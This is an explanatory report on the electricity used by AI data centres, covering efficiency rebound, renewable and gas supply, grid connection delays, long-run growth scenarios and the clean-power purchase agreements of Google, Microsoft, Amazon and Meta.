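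Weekly use of OpenRouter grew nearly 14,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026, from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI fell by 71% a year, which would make it about 27 times cheaper over those 32 months. With a price elasticity of 1, that would increase use roughly 27-fold, leaving a further 500-fold increase to explain. Price could explain all of the growth only if the elasticity were about 2.9. Long-run elasticities could be higher than the short-run estimates, but most of this growth probably had other causes, including OpenRouter's success in attracting customers.

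Better models are one of those causes, and their effect is hard to separate from that of lower prices because the two arrive together. Sellers usually release a new model that does more for the same money rather than cut the price of an existing one. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price of input tokens on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025, while the typical token came from an increasingly capable model. Customers used many more tokens over the same period. When Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with version 3.7, use shifted from the old model to the new one almost one for one. But Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new use without taking much from other models.

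Efficiency can also increase use without lowering prices for customers. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many, according to Wing. The total includes free features such as AI Overviews, the summaries that Google adds to search results. Users never paid for these summaries, but Google might not have added them to so many searches if each had cost as much to produce as it did in 2023. Studies of how customers respond to prices miss this kind of rebound.

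The figures for the whole industry in 2025, a tenfold fall in energy per task and about 15 times as many tasks, allow almost any conclusion. The rebound depends on how many tasks people and companies would have run without the gain in efficiency, assuming that prices fell as fast as energy per task:

| Tasks without the efficiency gain | Electricity without the gain | Electricity with the gain | Elasticity | Rebound |
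|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times as many | × 15 | × 1.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 times as many | × 5 | × 1.5 | 0.48 | 22% |
| 1.5 times as many | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | 1 | 100% |
| No more than before | × 1 | × 1.5 | 1.18 | 156% |

All four rows fit the same measurements. The last row is the least believable because it assumes that demand for AI would not have grown in 2025 at constant prices, despite better models and new products. The first is also unlikely, since the summer sale and the very cheap models on OpenRouter show that some customers use more when prices fall. Short-run price studies suggest a rebound well above zero but below 100%. If that is right, efficiency is saving electricity, but not enough to stop total use from growing.

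A randomized price experiment would be the best way to narrow the range. A large seller could offer discounts to a randomly chosen group of customers for a year or longer and record their total AI use, including what they buy from its competitors. More than 100,000 OpenRouter customers used the discounted models in the summer sale, and a payments company such as Ramp can see what a firm spends with every supplier. To measure the effect of better models, researchers would need to compare use before and after a new version replaces an old one at the same price.

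Either experiment could show the effect on electricity use only if companies also published the energy each model uses per token, counting generated, input and cached tokens separately. Researchers could then distinguish price cuts made possible by greater efficiency from those that reduce profits. Operators would also have to disclose how often customers' requests wait for capacity, because when requests are queued, any electricity saved by an efficiency improvement is immediately used to serve the next one.

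## How much renewable power is available, where and when

Efficiency gains have slowed the growth of AI's electricity use but not stopped it, so power companies have to generate more each year. Whether renewables can supply the extra power depends on how much sun and wind there is, how much land and material it takes to capture them, how fast companies can build new plants, and whether the power reaches a data centre when its servers are running. There is far more sun and wind than anyone could use, but the speed of building and the state of the grid are much tighter limits.

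### Sunlight, land and materials

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts) of sunlight. People use about 3.3 TW of electricity on average, so the sunlight absorbed in 15 minutes carries roughly as much energy as the electricity the world uses in a year. Most of that sunlight falls on oceans, forests and farmland, but a very small fraction would be enough to meet electricity demand.

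The land needed is also modest on a world scale. Solar panels generating about 350 kWh per square metre a year would have to cover some 82,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Austria, to match all the electricity the world uses. Matching the 950 TWh that data centres may use in 2030 would take about 2,700 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Luxembourg. Gaps between the rows of panels would at least double both areas.

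Land is a more serious problem for a single site. Large data centres draw about 75% of their grid capacity on average, according to EPRI figures that the IEA cites. A 1 GW site would therefore use 6.6 TWh a year and need 19 square kilometres of panels, about a third of the area of Manhattan, not counting the gaps between them. Few places on the edge of a large city have that much open land for sale, so most of the power has to come from elsewhere.

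The materials for solar panels and batteries are not especially rare, but a few countries process most of them. China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the most common type for storing grid power. It also has 95% of the market for high-purity silicon, the main material in most solar panels. The IEA notes that trade restrictions have affected batteries and the minerals used in power electronics over the past year. A longer dispute could slow solar and storage construction outside China.

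### The global sum

Renewable power is growing faster than ever. The IEA's *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,050 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, with more than 600 TWh of that coming from solar panels. Solar output grew by 450 TWh in 2024 and 620 TWh in 2025, so under this forecast its yearly increase would stay close to the 2025 level. If the yearly increase kept rising instead, more clean power would be available.

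Next to 1,050 TWh, the 93 TWh a year that data centres are likely to add looks easy to supply. But every other user wants more electricity too. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* expects world consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. That is about 1,100 TWh a year, compared with 700 TWh a year over the past decade. The full sum looks like this:

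| | Average change per year, 2026–2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Renewables | +1,050 |
| Nuclear | +80 |
| Gas | +180 |
| Coal | −95 |
| Total generation | +1,215 |
| Lost in power lines or used by power stations | −115 |
| Electricity demand | +1,100 |
| Data centres' part of that demand | +93 |

The amounts for nuclear, gas and coal are rough because they come from applying the IEA's growth rates to each source's share of about 31,000 TWh of generation. The table leaves out oil-fired generation, which is small and falling.

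Coal and gas generation together still grow by about 85 TWh a year. Supplying data centres' extra 93 TWh takes about 100 TWh of generation, including losses. If data centres stopped growing but the same wind farms, solar farms and reactors were still built, fossil generation would fall slightly instead of rising. If the full 100 TWh or so were cut from coal, coal generation would decline about twice as fast.

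By 2030 the delay would amount to about 510 TWh of fossil generation a year. This would emit roughly 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if the plants burn coal and 200 million if they burn gas, or between 1.5 and 3.6% of the 13,900 million tonnes that the IEA attributes to electricity generation today. This is an upper estimate, since technology companies' contracts have paid for some wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist. Any other new demand, such as air conditioning, delays the end of coal in the same way.

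Clean electricity supply can grow faster than demand in a favourable year. In 2025, renewables and nuclear together grew by more than total generation did, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Coal output fell by about 0.5% while gas rose by about 0.5%, which left fossil generation some 30 TWh lower. But demand grew by only 3% that year, partly because an early monsoon and mild weather reduced air conditioning use in India and Southeast Asia. Data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh growth in demand, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, and those 70 TWh were more than twice the fall in fossil generation.

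The IEA's mid-year update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (July 2026), forecasts demand growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, in line with the February forecast. It also raises the estimate of world consumption in 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh. This correction is nearly as large as the growth in data-centre use expected by 2030, so errors in the world total can easily hide the effect of data centres.

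The outlook for emissions has worsened, at least for a while. The February forecast showed emissions from electricity staying level through 2030. Then the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut off nearly 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, gas prices rose, and several Asian and European countries burned more coal. The IEA now expects emissions to rise by 1% in 2026 and stay level in 2027. It expects renewable output to grow by a little over 8% (roughly 900 TWh) in 2026, while demand grows by about 1,030 TWh. The average of 1,050 TWh a year therefore depends on faster building later in the decade.

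### Where the clean power is going

A world total does not show that China adds most new solar power while about half of all data centres are built in another country. China accounted for about 55% of the growth in solar output in 2025, and the IEA expects it to add 320 to 360 TWh of solar every year to 2030, more than the rest of the world combined.

| Region | Growth in demand, 2025–2030 (TWh) | What is expected to meet it |
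|---|---|---|
| China | 2,600 | Renewables and nuclear meet all of it; solar alone about 60% |
| India | 570 | Solar about half, coal a quarter |
| Southeast Asia | about 430 | Coal over a third, gas over a third, solar 15% |
| United States | 420 | Mostly gas, then solar, with a little more wind |
| European Union | 300 | Renewables meet all of it and replace some coal and gas |

Data centres account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand, in 2025 and in the forecast to 2030, but less than a tenth of the growth worldwide. They will add about 210 TWh to US demand over five years. Based on the IEA's shares and growth rates, US wind and solar generation should rise by about 310 TWh in the same period and gas by about 270 TWh, while coal should fall by about 200 TWh. If data centres did not grow and gas plants generated 210 TWh less as a result, three quarters of the increase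 in gas generation would disappear.

Even the decline in American coal power is uncertain. The US government has already delayed coal plant closures in response to rising demand, including from data centres, and the IEA warns that the rate of decline depends heavily on whether the closures go ahead. A data centre in Virginia or Ohio is therefore much more likely to keep a fossil plant running than one in the European Union, where renewables and nuclear power are together expected to supply 84% of electricity by 2030.

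### Reaching the right place

Solar farms and data centres need a grid connection before they can sell or buy power through the grid. Before connecting either, grid operators study how it would change power flows and what they would have to upgrade. *Why American data centers can't plug in*, an article in the magazine Works in Progress, describes a serious backlog in these studies. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, and the wait later rose to 55 months. The article concludes that the country has enough energy but too few connections.

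According to the IEA, connecting to the grid can take five to ten years in many places, while developers can build a data centre in one or two. Transformers take two to three years to arrive. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect, including renewable plants, batteries and large customers such as data centres. The IEA estimates that operators could connect 1,200 to 1,600 GW of the more advanced projects before grids are expanded. More than half of that would come from agreements that let the operator restrict supply at busy times, and the rest from technology that lets existing routes carry more power. In the longer term, annual spending on grids would have to rise by about half from the present $400 billion.

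Texas publishes data on requests to connect to its grid, so its figures are unusually clear. Requests from large customers, about three quarters of them data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, nearly three times the state's record demand. Developers have also applied to connect 225 GW of wind and solar.

If everyone in both queues built their projects, customers running at 48% of capacity, the world average for data centres, would use about 110 GW. Wind and solar farms running at perhaps 30% of capacity would generate about 68 GW, so other plants would have to supply the remaining 42 GW even in an average hour. Neither queue is a forecast, but the comparison suggests that Texas could not power a boom of that size with its planned renewables alone, despite its excellent wind and sun.

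Companies could put some AI data centres where wind and sun are plentiful, since a training run does not need to be near users, but they have mostly not done so. The IEA studied 21 very large AI sites in the United States, designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW each, and found 19 of them within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. Many will use far more power than the nearby city. Worldwide, over half of planned capacity is in existing clusters of data centres, where the grid is already busy. Some new clusters in Texas are closer to energy sources than to cities, and more may be built this way as connections near cities run out.

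### Reaching the right hour

Solar power is already too plentiful at some hours. In South Australia and California, wholesale electricity prices were below zero for about 20% of the first half of 2026, so generators paid others to take their power. In Spain the share rose from 10% to 17% in a year. Prices climb after sunset. During the European heatwaves of June 2026, the gap between the midday low and the evening peak reached $600 per megawatt-hour in several markets, the IEA reports.

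A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Solar panels generate about a fifth of their rated output on average, so the site would need 500 MW of them. If they produced power for ten hours a day, batteries would have to hold 1,400 MWh to cover the other fourteen. A battery that can supply 100 MW for four hours holds only 400 MWh. To get through a cloudy week, the site would need much more storage, wind power from somewhere with different weather, or a gas plant.

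The IEA finds that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can cover up to 80% of a data centre's demand hour by hour, at about the cost of buying the same amount of clean power over a year. Covering more than 80% costs more. Grids can also adapt. In Sweden and Finland, the share of hours with negative prices fell from around 6% to 2% in a year, as more customers and generators adjusted to the price.

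AI sites are less able than most electricity customers to run only when the sun shines, because their chips cost so much that owners want to keep them busy. Running only around midday would take about five times as many chips to do the same work in a day. Shifting work by a few hours, or pausing it on the evenings of the year when power is scarcest, is much more realistic.

### What data centres will run on in 2030

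The IEA projects that power stations will generate a little over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030. The data centres would use 950 TWh of this, and the rest would be lost on the way. Renewables would supply about 360 TWh, gas about 340 TWh, nuclear nearly 120 TWh, and coal, mostly in China, about a fifth of the total.

Renewables would more than double, growing by over 200 TWh, and gas would also more than double. Nuclear would grow from about 75 TWh, so coal and gas would have to supply about half of the growth. By early 2026, technology companies had announced plans linked to 45 GW of small modular reactors (factory-built nuclear plants), but the first should start only around 2030, too late to change these figures much.

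Carbon-free sources would therefore provide roughly 47% of data centres' electricity in 2030, up from about 45% now. Over the same five years, the carbon-free share of the world's electricity should rise from 42% to 50%. Data centres would go from using slightly cleaner electricity than the world average to using slightly dirtier electricity, mainly because so much of their growth is in the United States.

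Ostrovsky reports a similar trend. He estimates that the non-renewable share of data centres' energy rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the American grid. His 57% equals the IEA's combined shares for coal and gas in the United States, so he seems to leave nuclear out of the non-renewable total. He thinks data centres' non-renewable share may fall again by 2030 as more sites that now burn their own gas connect to the grid.

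These figures cover the plants that power the servers. The mix in a company's contracts can be much cleaner, because the wind farm it pays may be on another grid or generate electricity at other hours.

### Gas turbines beside the data centre

Developers who can't wait for the grid are planning their own power stations, almost all of them gas-fired and in the United States. The largest example so far is in Tennessee, where a data centre started up with more than 400 MW of gas turbines on site. The operator used them less after a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries came into service. Elon Musk's xAI used turbines for its Colossus data centre in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls. An analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *Time*, cited by Ostrovsky, found a sharp rise nearby in nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease.

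A private power station needs many spare turbines. Data centres aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW site needs ten 100 MW turbines running, and each is available 95% of the time. If it has only ten, all of them are available together just 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With fourteen, there are still about four hours a year when fewer than ten can run. With fifteen, that falls to half an hour, which batteries or diesel generators can cover.

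The IEA calculates that a site generating its own power needs 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand to match the reliability of a rich country's grid. The spare turbines help only if they fail independently. If one pipeline feeds them all, a break in supply stops every turbine, so some sites also need to store liquid fuel.

Machines that mostly stand idle add to the cost of power. The IEA estimates a cost of $180 to $220 per MWh with cheap American gas and turbines available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers pay as little as $60 in Texas and Louisiana. In Europe the cost would be $190 to $300, compared with an average industrial price of $150, which is why few developers outside the United States have tried this approach.

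Gas turbines also react too slowly to follow sudden changes in AI's power demand. In one documented case, the power draw of part of a training site jumped from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A fast type of turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output from standstill, so batteries have to absorb the jumps.

Far more onsite gas power has been announced than built. Planned gas plants for data centres' own use total about 100 GW, but the IEA counted only 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA also used satellite images to track 63 plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, three quarters of that capacity showed no sign of work, 10% was at the site-clearing stage, 11% had visible buildings, and about 5% was complete. A year earlier, nearly 90% had not started.

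A shortage of gas turbines will hold many of these projects back. Manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, and orders rose by 70% in 2025. New customers may wait five years or more for a turbine, which is as long as some would wait for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity by 2030, enough to serve 9 to 20 GW of demand after allowing for spare capacity. In the United States, that would cover 6 to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

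### Whether power is really a bottleneck

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. But Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The reasons, according to Ostrovsky, are that US generation has hardly grown for decades because demand did not grow either, and that steady prices suggest supply could have expanded. Companies that can afford AI chips can also afford electricity. They can install gas turbines quickly, as xAI did when it opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days, and add solar panels and batteries.

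An operator would gladly pay more for onsite power to open an AI data centre a year earlier, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. According to the IEA, an AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its chips, so a 1 GW site costs $40 to $50 billion, or about $9 billion a year over five years. At 70% of capacity, the site would use 6.1 TWh a year, which costs about $370 million at $60 per MWh and $1.2 billion at $200. Even expensive onsite power would therefore add less than a tenth to the yearly cost.

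Ostrovsky's other main argument is that the grid could supply more data centres if they used less power at peak times. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity in nearly all the others. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours, and did so at peak times, the American grid could meet another 76 GW of demand. He admits that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

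Both sides may be right because they are considering different time periods. Money can buy plants and power lines over ten years, but over two or three it mostly lets one buyer move ahead of another in the queue for turbines and transformers. xAI's 122-day build shows how fast one determined company could move before others wanted the same equipment. For now, the shortage of memory chips is probably limiting AI at least as much as power is, and the power shortage will matter more when chips become plentiful.

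The United States will probably find enough electricity for AI this decade, but on present plans a large part of it will come from gas, which is the quickest source to expand. Flexible data centres would make better use of the grid's spare capacity. In most hours, however, the idle plants burn gas or coal, because wind farms, solar farms and reactors already sell nearly all they can produce. Running AI in those hours would therefore increase emissions, except around midday in places such as California, where spare solar power is wasted. Solar farms are quick to build, but they have to join the same grid-connection queues as data centres, and they stop producing at sunset.

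### If growth continued after 2030

Some warnings about AI assume that today's growth will continue for decades. If data centres used 950 TWh in 2030 and their use doubled every five years after that, they would use 30,400 TWh in 2055, more than the 28,600 TWh of electricity the whole world uses now.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate:

| Growth after 2030 | Use in 2035 (TWh) | Doubling time | Years until use equals today's world total |
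|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every five years | 1,900 | 5 years | 25 |
| IEA's Lift-Off Case, continued | 1,637 | 7 years | 35 |
| IEA's Base Case, continued | 1,193 | 15 years | 73 |

Even in the IEA's highest case, demand takes more than five years to double. Similar forecasts have been wrong before, such as the claims around 1999 that computers would need half of America's electricity within twenty years. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) thinks AI's future demand is so uncertain that investors could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants and data centres that nobody needs.

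Cost would probably stop the doubling before a shortage of electricity did. The IEA estimates that data centres will cost $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, while their yearly electricity use grows by about 465 TWh. The doubling from 2050 to 2055 would add 15,200 TWh, about 33 times as much. At today's costs, that would require about $25 trillion a year, about a fifth of the world's current economic output.

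Only a much richer world could pay for that, and AI might help to create one. Ostrovsky mentions modelling by Epoch AI in which AI transforms economic growth and demand for computing keeps rising long after 2030. Such growth would also raise energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to economic growth could raise the world's total energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Even a 1% rise would roughly equal the energy data centres are likely to use that year.

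Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main limit on AI in the coming decades will be how much heat the Earth can shed. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. Solar and wind power are safe in this respect, they write, because they only redirect energy the sun was already delivering. Fossil fuels and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground.

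One analysis treats the problem as a heat budget. The world's total heat release equals today's level, minus what AI saves by making the economy more efficient, plus what AI itself uses, and it must stay below a planetary limit. The analysis suggests that AI would at first save far more than it used, but could eventually grow enough to exceed the limit. It recommends keeping total heat release at or below today's level.

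The physics is sound, but the paper gives no figure for the limit, for AI's savings or for the date when trouble would start. A rough calculation suggests the limit is a long way off. Generating another 28,600 TWh a year entirely from fossil or nuclear plants would release about 9 TW of heat, because those plants waste more energy than they turn into electricity. That is less than 0.02 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases and other human influences already cause about 3 watts per square metre of extra warming, more than 100 times as much.

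With a doubling every five years, waste heat would not reach the same level until about 2090. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the climate could tip suddenly, well before a simple calculation would predict, but they offer no evidence that so little added heat could cause this. Carbon dioxide from gas and coal plants is a much more urgent reason to care where AI's electricity comes from. By that measure, nuclear power belongs with wind and solar, although Zhu and Zhu's heat budget groups it with fossil fuels.

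## Whether clean-power contracts make AI's growth sustainable

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft say they buy as much renewable electricity each year as they use. Their contracts support letting AI grow if whoever adds a data centre also adds the clean power to run it, a position between relying on efficiency and limiting demand. Coal and gas plants would then burn no more fuel than before, and AI would take no clean power from heat pumps and electric cars.

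Technology companies are the main supporters of this view. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) prioritises investments that bring new power to grids. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), writes that the company invests in clean capacity on the grids that serve its data centres. Some investors want a firmer commitment. PRI, an investor network, lists a shareholder resolution that asked Meta for a plan to match the energy demand of its data-centre expansion with new renewable capacity or equivalent emission cuts. The resolution won 3.25% of the votes, though Meta's founder controls a majority of them. Analysts at the IEA have modelled how closely a company could match its demand with clean power, and at what cost.

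In its loosest form, the condition requires a company to buy enough clean electricity over a year, from any plant in the same country. A stricter form requires the electricity to come from new plants on the data centre's own grid that generate while the servers run. All four companies say they meet the loosest form, yet their latest reports show that their emissions rose by 16 to 45% in a year.

### How a power purchase agreement works

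In a power purchase agreement (PPA), a company agrees to buy the output of a particular plant for many years at a fixed price. Many PPAs are virtual, meaning the company and the plant exchange only money, not electricity. Suppose a company and a wind farm agree on $40 per MWh, and the farm sells its power on the wholesale market. When the market price is $30, the company pays the farm $10 per MWh, and when it is $55, the farm pays the company $15. The farm earns $40 per MWh either way, so a bank can lend for its construction with more confidence.

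The company also receives a certificate for each MWh, which entitles it to count that electricity as its own. Plant owners can sell certificates separately from the power.

Companies report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity they use by the average emission rate of the local grid. The market-based method lets them count electricity covered by certificates at the emission rate of the generating plant, which is zero for wind and solar. A data centre drawing 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, its location-based emissions are about 350,000 tonnes, but its market-based emissions are zero if wind or solar certificates cover all its electricity.

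Clean-power contracts and certificates do not change which power stations supply the servers. A data centre in Virginia can hold certificates from a solar farm in Texas, even though the Texas grid has only weak links to the rest of the country. The IEA therefore distinguishes a data centre's physical electricity mix from its "financial" one.

Claims of 100% renewable electricity can also include power that the company did not specifically buy. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, explains that Google's figure counts the renewable electricity already on its local grids. Outside Europe, no independent source provides grid averages that leave out renewable power other buyers have claimed, so two customers may count the same wind farm. Microsoft's contracts and on-site panels covered 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh it used in the year to June 2025,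 or 93%, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). It reached 100% by counting the renewable share of local grids.

### One day at a solar-powered data centre

Consider a data centre that draws a constant 100 MW and has a contract for all the output of a 500 MW solar farm on the same grid. In this invented example, the farm produces power from 7 am to 5 pm on a clear day:

| Hours | Data centre uses (MWh) | Solar farm produces (MWh) | Solar used at once (MWh) | Solar surplus (MWh) | Other plants supply (MWh) |
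|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–7 am | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| 7–9 am | 200 | 180 | 180 | 0 | 20 |
| 9–11 am | 200 | 540 | 200 | 340 | 0 |
| 11 am–1 pm | 200 | 960 | 200 | 760 | 0 |
| 1–3 pm | 200 | 540 | 200 | 340 | 0 |
| 3–5 pm | 200 | 180 | 180 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 pm–midnight | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Whole day | 2,400 | 2,400 | 960 | 1,440 | 1,440 |

If every day were like this one, the company would be 100% renewable under annual matching, which compares only the yearly totals. Hourly matching makes the comparison for each hour, so a surplus at noon cannot offset a shortfall at midnight. By that measure, the company is 960 ÷ 2,400, or 40%, renewable.

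If gas plants fill the gap at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, they emit 576 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the data centre that day. The solar surplus may avoid as much elsewhere if it lets other gas plants reduce their output at midday, in which case annual matching reflects the net effect fairly. But if the grid already has more solar power at noon than it can use, as California now does in many hours, the surplus replaces little or no gas power and the 576 tonnes are a net addition. Under annual matching, the company would report zero emissions in both cases.

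A battery can store the surplus for use at night. Ignoring losses, a 400 MWh battery would raise the hourly share to 57%, and a 960 MWh one would raise it to 80%. If the same panels produced only 800 MWh on a dull winter day, the hourly share could not exceed 33%, however large the battery. Covering that day with solar power alone would take three times as many panels, and most of their extra output would be surplus in summer.

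### What hourly matching costs

Hourly matching costs about the same as annual matching until it covers 80% of demand, the share the IEA thinks wind, solar and batteries can supply. Wind helps because it often blows at night and in winter. The cost rises as matching approaches 100%, mainly because the operator has to pay for storage it seldom uses. Hourly matching also protects against price spikes, since the operator buys less on the market when power is expensive.

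A steady source would make the last part easier. In the one-day example, a 40 MW geothermal plant would raise the hourly share from 40% to 65% without a battery. Companies that aim for full hourly matching therefore have a strong reason to buy nuclear and geothermal power, even at a higher price per MWh.

Google and Microsoft have both set targets to match their demand hour by hour with low-emission electricity by 2030. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the carbon-free share of the electricity used by Google's data centres fell from 66% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. Google bought enough renewable power to match all its consumption in both years, so the shortfall of about a third comes from the hours and places where its contracts did not supply enough carbon-free power.

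The average covers large differences between regions. In Asia-Pacific, where Google runs data centres in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, the carbon-free share was 13%, because land for wind and solar farms is scarce. A Google data centre in Mesa, Arizona, runs on 86% clean electricity, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The IEA's 80% is therefore a plausible goal in a sunny country with plenty of open land, but a very distant one in Singapore.

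Microsoft's commitment looks less certain because its executives considered shelving the hourly target, according to Fortune (2026). Google has begun to buy hourly certificates, which record when a plant generated each unit of power, but Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026) describes the supply as limited.

A company could cut more emissions by buying clean power where the grid is dirtiest than by matching its own servers' demand hour by hour. A solar farm that replaces coal saves about a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, while one in California may save almost nothing at noon. This is a good reason to choose locations carefully, but the data centre's own grid would still need a plant, usually gas, ready to supply it after sunset. If every buyer chose the cheapest clean MWh, most of the money would go to solar power, and little to the storage and firm power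 that grids need at night.

### Whether contracts lead to new plants

Additionality means that a purchase leads to clean generation that would not otherwise have been built. Nobody can observe what developers would have built without the contract, so the evidence is indirect.

Certificates from existing plants are the weakest kind of clean-power contract. A solar farm that opened ten years ago will keep running whether or not anyone buys its certificates, and a developer can't borrow against a short contract. Microsoft bought many such certificates until February 2025. After it stopped, its reported emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945% in a year, while its electricity use rose by 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). Under the location-based method, which ignores certificates, emissions rose by 21%, so almost all of the jump came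 from the change in accounting. Microsoft's earlier figures had depended heavily on certificates that it now calls "non-additional".

Long contracts with unbuilt plants are much better evidence. S&P Global credits Google with helping to finance dozens of projects, because its long-term commitments to pay give developers the guaranteed revenue they seek. Data-centre companies also buy enough to affect the market. They signed about 65% of renewable PPAs in the United States over the past five years, the IEA reports, and technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate renewable PPAs worldwide in 2025.

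But a developer with a good site might have found another buyer. Where grid connections are scarce, a contract may also affect which solar farm connects first without changing how many connect. Some of the contracted plants would have been built anyway, and that share probably differs a lot between a crowded grid such as that of Texas and a country where wind and solar developers still struggle to find buyers.

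A rough calculation shows how much this fraction matters. Google estimates that the clean-energy deals it signed in 2025 will supply about as much electricity each year as Greece uses, or 48 TWh, once all the plants are running. Its data centres' consumption grew by about 12 TWh in 2025, so the deals would cover that growth even if only a quarter of the contracted power were additional. If consumption kept growing at 37% a year, however, it would rise by more than 48 TWh in less than three years, and nearly all of the contracted power would have to be additional to cover the increase.

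Many of the plants are also years from operating. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that Meta has contracts for more than 30 GW of clean capacity, but less than half of it is generating. About half of Microsoft's contracted capacity is still being planned, according to S&P Global (2026). Until the plants are running, the servers use whatever power the grid can supply.

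### Nuclear and geothermal contracts

Nuclear and geothermal plants could fill the hours that solar and wind miss, but few of the contracts will deliver new power before 2030. These deals, which S&P Global and the IEA describe, range from plants already in operation to types that nobody has yet run commercially:

| Buyer and plant | Capacity (MW) | Adds clean power? | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
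| Amazon: Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 | No, unless it would have closed | Already running |
| Microsoft: Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 | Yes, by restarting a closed reactor | 2027 |
| Google: Duane Arnold nuclear plant, Iowa | 615 | Yes, by restarting a closed reactor | 2029 |
| Google: Ormat geothermal plants, Nevada | 150 | Yes | 2028–2030 |
| Google: Kairos small reactors, Tennessee | 500 | Yes | 2030–2035 |
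| Google: Commonwealth fusion plant, Virginia | 200 | Yes, if it works | Early 2030s |

The Susquehanna plant has run since the 1980s. If Amazon takes its output, other customers on the same grid must replace what they lose, probably with more gas. Google's 20-year deal for 670 MW from two old hydroelectric plants in Pennsylvania raises the same problem. Contracts to restart closed plants are more convincing. Three Mile Island's owner closed Unit 1 in 2019 because it was losing money, and Microsoft's contract gives the present owner a reason to reopen it. Unit 2, which melted down in 1979, is not part of the deal.

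These amounts are small compared with the growth in demand. Google's four deals in the table total 1,465 MW. At 90% of capacity, the plants would generate about 11.5 TWh a year, roughly as much as the increase in Google's data-centre consumption in 2025 alone. The last plant may not open until 2035.

The deals may matter more for the new power technologies they support. Google financed a geothermal pilot in Nevada by Fervo, a company that drills deep wells to reach hot rock. The pilot began operating in 2023. In 2025, the state's regulators approved a plan for the local utility to buy 115 MW from a larger Fervo plant and resell it to Google. If such plants become cheaper, other electricity users will benefit too. Meta has agreements for more than 6 GW of nuclear capacity with several suppliers, and Microsoft has backed the fusion company Helion. Trellis reports that Google has not ruled out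 using natural gas for new data centres before such plants open.

### Google's record in 2025

Data-centre companies signed renewable power purchase agreements for more than 40 TWh a year in 2025, about 40% of it in the United States, according to the IEA. In Europe the volume rose from about 1.5 TWh in 2021 to nearly 15 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects contracted renewable power to equal half of the electricity that commercial data centres use by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2021.

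The IEA's 40 TWh would cover somewhat more than half of the growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025. Google estimates 48 TWh for its own deals, more than the IEA's figure for the whole industry, so the two evidently count different things. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) includes energy storage and other agreements that give Google certificates, and warns that actual generation may differ from the contracted amounts.

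Google's figures for 2025 are the best test of the condition, because few companies have bought more clean power:

- Electricity use rose by 37%. Data centres alone used 42 TWh, up 38%.
- New agreements covered more than 12 GW of clean energy, a company record.
- Emissions from its own operations and purchased electricity fell by 2%.
- Supply-chain emissions rose by 25%.
- The carbon-free share of data centres' electricity stayed about flat, at 65%.

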